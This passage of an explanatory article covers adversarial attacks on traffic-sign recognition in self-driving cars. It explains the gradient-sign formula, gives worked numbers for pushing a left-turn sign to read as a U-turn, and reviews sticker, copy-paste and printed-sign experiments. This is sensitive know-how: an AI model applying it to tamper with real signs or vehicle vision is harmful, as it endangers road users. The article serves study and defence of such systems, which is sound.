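# Modified traffic signs that image classifiers misread in autonomous driving, and the left-turn and U-turn example

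## How a car reads a road sign

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a car's software that finds road signs in camera images and identifies what they mean. Carmakers introduced it around 2008 for round speed-limit signs, and it is now common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found sign-reading cameras in at least 13 of them. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do most of the sign reading.

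Researchers have studied a weakness in these networks since 2013. A small change to a sign, or to the picture of it, can make a network classify it as a different sign while a person still reads it correctly. In a simple case, a network classifies a left-turn sign as a U-turn sign. The steps between the camera and the steering wheel determine where such an error starts and how far it spreads.

### From the camera frame to a small picture

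A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a German left-turn sign, a blue disc with a white arrow, covers the last 60 metres in a little over four seconds. A camera running at 25 frames per second records about 108 pictures in that time, and the sign is tiny in most of them. In Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset*, a collection of Swedish road recordings made with a 1.3-megapixel camera, a motorway sign 90 cm across is about 50 pixels wide at 30 metres. A 60 cm disc would be about 33 pixels wide at that distance and fill less than a thousandth of the picture.

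The software first has to find the sign. It uses a detector, a network that takes the whole frame and returns boxes around the objects it was trained to detect, usually with a name for each. Wang and colleagues describe two families of detectors. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object and then examine each one, which makes them accurate. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do everything in a single pass and are faster.

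In many designs, a second network then identifies the sign. The software crops the image to the box, resizes the crop to a fixed shape and passes it to this classifier, which assigns it to one class from a fixed list. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), a survey of the field, treats detection and classification as separate tasks. A detector can miss a sign or report one that isn't there, while a classifier, which receives a sign that has already been found, can only assign it the wrong class. Most academic attacks have targeted classifiers, so their results describe only one step of the process.

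A common input size is 48 by 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 6,912 numbers whether the sign was 15 pixels wide or 200. Shrinking a large picture to this size removes detail, and enlarging a very small one makes it blurry.

### Scores and confidence

The classifier passes those numbers through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, the early layers slide small filters across the picture and respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Training sets the strengths of the network's connections, called weights. The software shows the network labelled pictures and adjusts the weights a little each time to raise the correct class's score relative to the others.

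A score can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. To turn scores into confidences that add up to 100%, the usual formula (called softmax) raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

confidence of class i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score of j) over all classes j

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only three signs and gives the left-turn picture scores of 4, 2 and 1. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. These add up to 64.7, and the first is 84.4% of that total. The table compares this with a second picture, in which a change to the sign has lowered the first score by 1 and raised the second by 1.5. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

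| Class | Score, original | Confidence, original | Score, altered | Confidence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left ahead | 4.0 | 84.4% | 3.0 | 35.9% |
| Ahead only | 2.0 | 11.4% | 3.5 | 59.2% |
| Keep left | 1.0 | 4.2% | 1.0 | 4.9% |

The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so its output changes from "turn left" to "ahead only" as soon as the "ahead only" score exceeds the "turn left" score. The confidences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them.

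The shares always add up to 100% over the classes on the list, so a plain softmax classifier has no "none of these" option and labels even a sign from outside the list. A confidence of 99% reflects how far one class's score lies above the others, not a 99% chance that the label is right. A network can score the wrong class far above the correct one.

### Many frames, and a map

A car rarely has to rely on a single image of a sign. Tracking software links the boxes that belong to the same physical sign from frame to frame, and the system can then take a majority vote of the individual readings. Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They took German recordings of cars approaching signs, added simulated rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other defects, and tested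 a classifier on runs of ten images. The classifier misread 7.89% of single images. With a majority vote over all the images seen so far, the error rate averaged 5.57% and fell to 3.69% by the tenth image.

That is a real gain, but it would be much larger if the errors were independent. With a 7.89% chance of error in each reading, a vote of ten would then fail in fewer than one case in a thousand. Groß and colleagues explain that fog or dirt on the lens stays put or changes slowly, so the same mistake recurs in frame after frame. A sticker on a sign also stays there for the whole approach. Voting should therefore help most against errors that appear in only a few frames, and less against a modification that causes misreadings from many distances and angles.

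How long the system stores a reading also matters. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary object tracking holds a result for less than three seconds, while many commercial systems keep a sign in memory until the car passes it.

Some systems also compare the reading with a digital map. An early speed-limit reader, described in *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009), detected about 90% of signs while running on an ordinary laptop, and its developers had begun to combine it with limits stored in navigation maps. Their reasons still hold. The map gives the limit when a lorry hides the sign, and the camera detects temporary limits at roadworks that the map lacks. In *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) notes that speed-assistance systems that perform well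 use both maps and cameras.

When the sign reading and the map disagree, the car needs a rule for which to use. A draft of the EU rules on speed assistance that included ETSC's edits gave real signs precedence over any other information. This makes sense at roadworks, but it would also let a misread sign override a correct map.

Other sensors are little help in reading signs. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that a flat disc stands at the roadside, but it cannot correct a misreading because, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, sign reading relies on camera images alone.

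### What the car does with the answer

How much harm a misread sign can do depends on how much of the driving the car does. The SAE J3016 standard defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with speed, steering or both while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and hands back control when it needs to. At level 4, it needs no driver within a limited area. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) describes how the role of sign reading grows as the level rises, from showing a sign on the dashboard to acting on it.

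In a car that only displays the speed limit, misreading the sign puts the wrong number on the dashboard. The driver can still see the real sign, so the error is harmful mainly when the driver missed the sign and trusts the display.

Cars that respond to the speed limit are now common in Europe, where EU law requires intelligent speed assistance in new models. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. Under the Commission's draft of the annex, a system must inform the driver of the limit and either warn the driver or control the speed. If the system reads a 50 sign as 30, it may give needless warnings or make the accelerator push back, and if it reads a 30 sign as 50, it may fail to warn a speeding driver. The Commission stresses that the driver stays in full control of the speed throughout. Cruise control that adopts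 each new limit automatically carries more risk, since it may speed up or brake before the driver notices the error. Misreading a left-turn sign as a U-turn sign would probably not affect either system, because both deal only with speed.

A driverless car has no human driver to overrule a misread sign. Its planner, the software that chooses path and speed, may act on the sign directly, and Wang and colleagues list traffic violations, sudden emergency braking and speeding as possible results. But a car that mistakes another sign for a U-turn sign does not necessarily make a U-turn, because the planner also uses a route, a map and data on the surrounding traffic, and a U-turn may fit none of them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a given company's planner puts on the sign, since commercial systems are closed.

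### The two collections behind most of the research

Because those systems are closed, academic researchers mostly train classifiers of their own, and they do it on two public collections of sign photographs.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds 51,840 pictures of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010, as described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Each sign appears in 30 pictures, taken at intervals as the car drove up to it, and the smallest are 15 pixels across. About a third of the pictures show speed limits. *A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers* (Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay, 2021) reproduces a list of the classes, which has one for "turn left ahead" but none for any U-turn sign. This matters for the example in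 the next section.

The American collection, UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, has 7,855 labelled signs of 47 types in 6,610 video frames. The frames come from several cameras, some in colour and some in greyscale, and the smallest sign measures 6 by 6 pixels. Because LISA supplies whole frames rather than cropped signs like GTSRB, it can train detectors as well as classifiers. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015) later almost doubled its size and added video in *Detection of US Traffic Signs*. They also warned that signs differ so much between countries that a system that works well in Europe may fail in the United States. The same caution applies to attack results, because they come from one list of signs and one set of pictures.

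### The 2011 competition

GTSRB became well known through a two-round contest in which a network read signs better than people did. In the first round, held online in January 2011, the best entry classified 98.98% of the test pictures correctly and human volunteers 98.81%, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, give the human figure as 99.81%, but this must be an error, since their table ranks the volunteers below an entry with 98.97%.

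The final took place at a conference in San Jose later that year, on 12,630 new pictures. A team from the Swiss institute IDSIA won with a committee of convolutional networks that averaged their outputs and scored 99.46%. The organisers also split the pictures among 32 people, who averaged 98.84%, and had the best of eight candidates from a trial label the entire set, which gave 99.22%. On the full set, those rates amount to about 68 mistakes for the committee, 99 for the best person and 147 for the average person.

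The committee was the only program to beat the best person, and its lead is statistically significant. The second-best program, a single network from New York University, scored 98.31%, below the average volunteer. The test also put people at a disadvantage, because they had to identify signs in small, blurred image crops without the surroundings a driver sees. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in images too coarse to make out the digits. That person made no mistakes on the blue mandatory signs, which include "turn left ahead", and the committee got 99.89% of them right.

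The winning committee made different kinds of errors. One yellow diamond sign, so overexposed that its colour had washed out, caused more than 15% of them. Reflections and graffiti caused a few others, on pictures that people found easy. Later entries scored higher on the same test, and the leaderboard of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark lists a network at 99.71% accuracy. All these figures are for signs that nobody had altered to cause a mistake.

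### The vocabulary of attacks

In computer security, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a network misclassifies it while a person would still judge it correctly. One example is a left-turn sign with a few grey marks that the classifier reads as "ahead only" but drivers still read as "turn left". The change, here the grey marks, is called the perturbation. A sign that someone has painted over completely is not an adversarial example, because people could not read it either.

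A digital attack changes the image file after the camera has taken it. The attacker can set each pixel exactly, but on a real road would first need access to the car's computer. A physical attack changes the sign, its lighting or its surroundings, for instance by putting a sticker on the arrow. The change must still fool the classifier at different distances and angles, in different weather, and after the camera has processed the image.

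Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack is designed to produce one particular wrong answer, such as a left-turn sign read as "ahead only". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, which makes it easier. For attacks on detectors, Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which keep the car from detecting a real stop sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a stop sign that does not exist.

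Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. Someone who trains a GTSRB classifier and then attacks it has this knowledge and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most submit images and see the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. White-box tests show the worst case, while an attack on a production car is normally black-box.

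A change designed to fool one network often fools others too, an effect called transfer. An attacker could design a sticker that fools a home-made classifier, put it on a real stop sign and hope that a passing car makes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to commercial cars, whose software outsiders cannot inspect.

Papers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the intended error. Interpreting this rate requires knowing what counted as an attempt and what counted as a success. Suppose a classifier sees 100 pictures of an altered left-turn sign and misreads 70 of them, including 20 as "ahead only". The untargeted success rate, which counts any misreading, is 70%, and the targeted rate for "ahead only" is 20%. The unit of counting matters too. If a car drives past an altered stop sign ten times and misses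 it in 60% of the frames on each pass, but recognises it at least once every time, the success rate is 60% when counted by frames and zero when success means that the car never recognised the sign during a pass.

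## Small pixel changes, and the left-turn sign read as a U-turn

The first adversarial examples were digital attacks on images unrelated to traffic. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took handwritten digits and photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it misclassify them. A sign classifier computes scores from pixel values in the same way, so it has the same weakness.

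### The smallest change that works

Researchers had good reason to expect that tiny changes to an image wouldn't affect how a network classifies it. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after a change too small to see, and a network that correctly classifies thousands of new photographs should also correctly classify a nearly identical copy of one of them.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. They picked a wrong class and looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network choose it, while every pixel value stayed between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they used a standard search routine that balances two quantities:

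minimise c × (size of the perturbation) + (loss of the altered picture for the wrong class)

The loss is the number that training reduces. It is high when the network gives a class low confidence and falls towards zero as the confidence approaches 100%. The constant c sets how much the perturbation's size counts. In this targeted white-box attack, the researchers varied c until the search returned a small perturbation that worked.

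The method succeeded on every network and picture the researchers tried. With AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they drew photographs at random and altered each one until the network classified it as an ostrich. They measured the change as the square root of the average squared difference in pixel values, which averaged 0.0065 over 64 pictures. That is less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale that ordinary image files use.

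Random noise of that strength does almost nothing, because the pattern of a change matters much more than its size. On the handwritten digits, perturbations of about 0.06 designed to cause errors reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong left the digits hardly readable for people, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

The same perturbations also fooled other networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations designed against a network from the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same layout from the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the perturbations to a strength of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while equally strong noise caused 2.7%. Enlarged perturbations designed against the second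 network caused a 27% error rate in the first. The smallest perturbations therefore transferred only weakly, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a change that is both invisible and effective against an unknown network.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occur because they sit in small "pockets", so rare that ordinary test pictures almost never fall into one, but spread so densely that nearly every picture is close to one. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change. These limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives an upper limit of about 790,000 for all eight layers together. A limit this high doesn't prove that a harmful small change exists, although a low enough limit would have ruled one out.

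### Many small pushes in one direction

A year later, two of the same researchers and a colleague offered a simpler explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total is

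change in score = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. The limit ε stays the same however large the picture is, but n grows with the picture. With enough values, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the whole network as linear in the neighbourhood of one picture. In place of fixed weights they used the gradient, a list of slopes that give the effect of a slight change in each pixel value on the loss. The attack is then a single formula, the fast gradient sign method:

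x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, y the correct class and θ the network's weights. J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function reduces each non-zero component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but it takes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss.

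This takes much less computation than the 2013 search, because it needs only one calculation per picture. In the best-known example, a network called GoogLeNet first classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After the photograph's pixel values were changed by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. On handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered pictures and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Changing pixels by a quarter of the brightness range is a lot for a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people could still read them easily. On small colour photographs whose pixel values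 had a typical spread of about 0.5, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% with ε at 0.1.

In their simplest test, a linear classifier had to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. It misread 1.6% of the original pictures and 99% of the altered ones. Because the classifier was linear, the researchers could display the worst possible perturbation directly. It was a speckled pattern that a person would not connect with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

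### The left-turn sign in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to a road sign. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only "turn left ahead" from "U-turn" and receives a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The scores and slopes below are invented for illustration.

For a clean photograph of the left-turn sign, the left-turn score is 4.0 higher than the U-turn score. With two classes, the softmax formula depends only on this lead:

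confidence in "turn left ahead" = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

A lead of 4.0 gives 98.2%. Suppose that each pixel value raises or lowers the lead by 0.05 per unit, where one unit is the range from black to full brightness. Changing one value across that whole range could lower the lead only from 4.0 to 3.95, and the answer would stay the same.

The attacker instead changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, each in the direction that reduces the lead. The combined shift is

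3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 4.8

The lead falls from 4.0 to −0.8, and the classifier reports a U-turn with about 69% confidence. Other sizes of change give these results:

| Change to each value | Shift of the lead | New lead | Confidence, turn left | Confidence, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1/255 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| 4/255 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| 7/255 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 44.6% | 55.4% |
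| 8/255 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| 16/255 | 9.6 | −5.6 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 0.09

The lead stays close to 4.0 and the confidence close to 98%. The worst pattern is about 55 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, another common input size, the factor would be about 388. This is why the networks of 2013 could classify images correctly despite heavy noise but misclassified them after changes too small to see.

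An attacker could also change a few pixels a lot, as a sticker does. At 0.05 per unit, overcoming a lead of 4.0 requires moving 80 values across their full range, or about 27 of the 1,024 pixels. In practice it would take more, since a value can move that far only if it starts at the opposite extreme.

### Where the linear picture fails

Unlike in this example, the slopes in real networks differ from pixel to pixel, so some changes matter much more than others. Pixel values also have limits, so trying to brighten a white arrow that is already at full brightness has no effect.

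More importantly, the slopes change as the picture changes. A ReLU network is linear only within a region where the same units stay on. When a perturbation moves the picture across a region's boundary, some units switch on or off and the slopes change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from a picture to its gradient-sign version and found that the two lie in different regions. The path also crossed significantly more boundaries than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

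That conclusion applies only to the strict version, in which the original and the altered picture share one set of slopes. A looser version could still be true, because if the slopes change only a little at each boundary, a path can cross many boundaries while the wrong score keeps rising. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the scores for one digit as they increased ε and saw lines made of long, nearly straight pieces, with the wrong answers stable over a wide range. This result comes from one digit on one network, but it also counts against the idea that errors lie in tiny pockets, because a path through pockets would pass in and out of error.

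Goodfellow and colleagues thought that perturbations transfer because different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same data. To test this, they made perturbations to fool a deep network and showed the altered pictures to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A much less linear network, which compares a picture with stored patterns, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linear behaviour accounts for a large part of the shared errors, but not all of them.

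The less linear network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, so software could have recognised them as doubtful. But networks of this type generalise poorly, and the researchers tried and failed to train deeper versions. They concluded that modern networks are easy to fool because of the same features that make them easy to train.

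Averaging the outputs of several networks, as the winner of the 2011 sign-reading contest did, gave little protection in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Perturbations designed against a group of twelve networks caused an error rate of 91.1%, and those designed against a single member still caused 87.9%. Training networks on noisy digits barely helped either, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack. A deep network can learn some resistance if its training includes changes in the harmful directions. Training a larger network on gradient-sign examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%, though only against the same kind of attack.

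Theorists are still studying the small pixel changes that mislead image classifiers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and studies convolutional networks, which sign classifiers commonly use.

### From digits to traffic signs

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) searched systematically around given pictures for adversarial examples and found some for a network trained on GTSRB, the German sign collection. The same method led a network trained on photographs to classify a boxer as a Rhodesian ridgeback and a Great Pyrenees as a kuvasz. The breeds in each pair look rather alike.

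Later, Aung and colleagues attacked a GTSRB classifier with the gradient-sign method and a second technique that concentrates on the most influential pixels. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.77% to 55.88%. The altered signs looked noticeably different from the originals, possibly because the researchers had set no limit on the size of the changes. The experiment confirmed that sign classifiers share the weakness, but it didn't establish how small a change would have been enough.

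All these attacks were digital, and someone with enough access to a car's computer to use one could probably cause more harm in easier ways. The experiments matter mainly because they revealed the weakness that physical attacks exploit.

### Where the left-turn and U-turn example comes from

The left-turn sign read as a U-turn is an illustration, and no published experiment appears to report this error. A classifier trained on GTSRB could not make it because that dataset has no U-turn class, so testing for it would require a network trained on both signs.

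A classifier could still plausibly misread a left-turn sign as a U-turn sign. A typical left-turn arrow rises from the bottom of the sign and bends to the left. Where traffic drives on the right, a typical U-turn arrow does the same but then continues round until it points back down. The signs often share colours too, and differ mainly in the upper left, where one arrow ends and the other turns downwards. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, that difference may cover a few dozen pixels.

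When two classes look this similar, a classifier's score for the correct one is likely to be only slightly higher, so a smaller change to the image can make it choose the other. The dog breeds fit this explanation. The classes don't have to look alike, though, since Szegedy and colleagues got all sorts of photographs classified as ostriches. A digital attack also wouldn't have to redraw the arrow. The speckled pattern that caused 3s to be read as 7s resembled neither digit, and a perturbation that caused a left-turn sign to be read as a U-turn could be just as hard for a person to interpret.

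### A model car that mistook "forward" for "left"

The nearest measured case comes from a small indoor car. In *Physical Interference Attacks on Autonomous Driving*, Bi and Qu (2025) built the car with a single camera and a Jetson Nano, a palm-sized computer, and made 12 signs in four classes: forward, left, right and stop. In one test, the network classified a plain "forward" sign correctly with a confidence of 1, but classified it as "left" with a confidence of 0.94 when it had a sticker on it. The caption for this test doesn't identify the sticker.

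Bi and Qu did not calculate their stickers from a gradient. They used things that might turn up on a real sign, such as a QR code, a smiley face and coloured bars, and also tried a changing background without any sticker. They trained three networks on 3,700 pictures and tested every sign ten times per condition, at different distances and angles. The share of correct readings was as follows:

| Condition | ResNet18 | MobileNet | AlexNet |
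|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign | 100% | 86% | 85% |
| Changing background | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| Smiley face | 89% | 73% | 70% |
| Coloured bars | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| QR code | 40% | 34% | 30% |

The QR codes left AlexNet only slightly more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four classes. But the networks had learned from just 12 home-made signs, in the same kind of indoor setting as the tests. A QR code is also a large, high-contrast pattern that can hide part of an arrow. The experiment shows that a network with narrow training can fail on ordinary clutter, which differs from a perturbation designed to exploit the network's weaknesses.

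In a second study, *Copy-paste attacks*, Bi and Qu used stickers intended to produce a particular result. They copied pieces of one sign and stuck them on another, for example a left arrow on a right-turn sign or the letters "OP" from a stop sign on a left-turn sign. They tested 16 signs and ten such patterns, some of which combined several pieces. ResNet18 read 91% of the plain signs correctly and 43% of those with copied pieces. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 70% to 27%, and that of a network the researchers had modified to resist interference fell from 94% to 60%.

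Stickers especially reduced recognition of left-turn signs. ResNet18 recognised 95% of them without stickers but only 22% with them. In one example, the confidence in "left" fell from 0.88 to 0.04. The stickers also produced some of the intended errors, including a right-turn sign read as "stop", but not all of them. A forward sign with the letters "ST" was still read as "forward", and the network reported "left" only with a combination of pieces.

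Bi and Qu counted an attack as successful whenever no class had a confidence above 0.5. In such a case, the car might fail to choose between two actions rather than take a wrong one. The 43% figure therefore means that the car failed to read the sign properly in the other 57% of tests, but an unknown share of these produced the error the sticker was meant to cause.

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Shi and Qu, 2025) combined QR codes, coloured bars and graffiti on one sign, and reported that the mixture reduced the model car's accuracy by 38%. A modified network still read 63% of the signs correctly.

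In these experiments, the model car carried out whichever action had the highest confidence, and it had no other sensor to check the reading. A misclassified sign therefore led almost automatically to a wrong turn, which would not be true of a full-size car with a route and a map.

### What a car would do after the error

If a driverless car misreads a left-turn sign as a U-turn sign and its planner uses that reading, the consequences depend on where the sign is. The following cases assume right-hand traffic.

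At an ordinary junction, a left turn and a U-turn begin in the same way. The car slows down, signals left and waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic. In a U-turn, it then keeps turning past the side road until it faces back the way it came. This takes more time and width than a left turn, and on a narrow road the car might have to stop and reverse in the middle of the junction. Drivers behind it expect it to take the side road, and a driver turning right out of that road would be heading for the same lane as the car.

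On a divided road, a U-turn can be normal. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models know local driving rules, describes how a car should behave at an opening in the central strip. In the United States, the car should make the turn if a sign permits it and it is safe. In China, it should prefer not to turn unless the turn is clearly allowed, and in Singapore it should use the lane set aside for U-turns. Indian four-lane roads have such openings about every two kilometres, and safety studies treat the openings as hazardous.

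Some roads replace the left turn with a U-turn. *From Maneuver to Mishap* (2025), a review of U-turn safety, describes the "Michigan left", in which drivers who want to go left either continue past the junction or turn right at it, then make a U-turn further on. A car that made a U-turn by mistake at a proper U-turn opening might lose only a few minutes. The main danger would be joining fast traffic in the opposite direction, though the car's other sensors could still help it wait for a gap.

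On a one-way street, a U-turn would point the car towards oncoming traffic and could cause a head-on collision. This is the worst of the three cases, but also the easiest to prevent with a map, since digital maps normally record the direction of one-way streets.

### Why some errors cost more than others

An attack success rate counts all these outcomes as the same error. A cost matrix separates them, with a row for each actual sign, a column for each possible reading, and a number in each cell for the harm that combination would cause. The numbers below are invented. They run from 0 (no harm) to 10 (a likely serious crash) and assume a driverless car that acts on the reading.

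| Actual sign | Read as "turn left" | Read as "U-turn" | Read as "ahead only" | Read as "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| U-turn | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ahead only | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The matrix is not symmetrical. Reading "ahead only" as "stop" has a penalty of 2 because the car halts for no reason and may surprise the driver behind it, while the reverse error has a penalty of 10 because the car may drive into crossing traffic. The penalty of 6 for reading a left-turn sign as a U-turn applies to an ordinary junction. It might be 3 at an opening on a divided road and 10 in a one-way street, so a realistic matrix would have to vary by location.

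Misreadings of unaltered signs also differ in how serious they are. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives two frequent confusions as examples. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car accelerate well beyond the safe speed. Reading a school crossing as a cycle crossing is less serious because both signs warn the driver to take care.

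Weighting mistakes by severity can also change the interpretation of an experiment. The detailed results for ResNet18 and the QR codes imply that the network output "stop" in about 47 of 120 tests, although only 30 of them showed a stop sign. Of its 71 or so mistakes, about 16 were missed stop signs and roughly 33 were needless stops. On this invented scale, the needless stops would add up to about 66 points. The missed signs, at 9 or 10 points each, would add up to at least 144, more than twice as many.

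A planner could use such a matrix to choose its action by multiplying each cost by the classifier's confidence in that row's sign, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the lowest total. Suppose it can also ignore the sign and proceed slowly by the map, at a fixed cost of 1. After the change of 8/255, the classifier gives 30.6% to "turn left" and 69.4% to "U-turn". Making a U-turn then has an expected cost of 0.306 × 6, or 1.8, and turning left has one of 0.694 × 4, or 2.8. Ignoring the sign has the lowest cost, so the attack fails even though the classifier chose the wrong class.

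This calculation works only while the classifier remains unsure. With a pixel change of 16/255, the classifier's confidence in the U-turn rises to 99.6%, and the expected loss from making one falls to 0.02. The planner would then choose the U-turn, because the attack has corrupted the confidences it relies on.

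## Stickers and posters on real signs

A car's camera photographs a sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, and an attacker who can change only the sign can't control either. In 2017 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether any change to a sign could make a neural network misread it under those conditions.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed photographs altered to fool an image classifier, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a network still misclassified them. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that such experiments used one close-up picture of each print, while a car sees a sign from many distances.

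### Printed stop signs at two distances

To test this, Lu and colleagues photographed 180 stop signs from a car. For 100 of the pictures, they calculated changes meant to make the detector YOLO miss the sign. They used the gradient-sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and the search that Szegedy and colleagues had introduced in 2013. The gradient-sign changes were large, at 51 of the 255 brightness steps. The researchers then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small signs corresponds to a few metres on a road. YOLO found a stop sign in the following share of the photographs:

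| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Gradient sign, one step | 57% | 29% |
| Gradient sign, repeated | 29% | 27% |
| 2013 search | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the repeated method cut the detection rate by more than half, but at 1.5 metres the altered signs were detected about as often as the unaltered one. Lu and colleagues explained that the camera could no longer resolve the fine patterns from further away.

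The evidence is weaker than it looks, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to lower the detection rate further. Distance also doesn't always weaken a perturbation. In the same experiment, the researchers showed YOLO some signs that they had altered to fool a sign classifier, and these changes happened to be coarser. The one-step version lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. A coarse perturbation can therefore work better from further away.

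Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It once reported a sports ball, but only in two frames, and a majority vote across all frames of the approach would have corrected the error. The researchers asked whether anyone could construct a change that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

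### Averaging over many views

Each change in that experiment was calculated from a single picture, so the method did not favour patterns that would also work from other positions. Researchers at OpenAI soon included other views in the calculation. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) describes how they produced a picture of a cat that a network misclassified at several sizes, and another that also fooled it when rotated, although the second looked tampered with.

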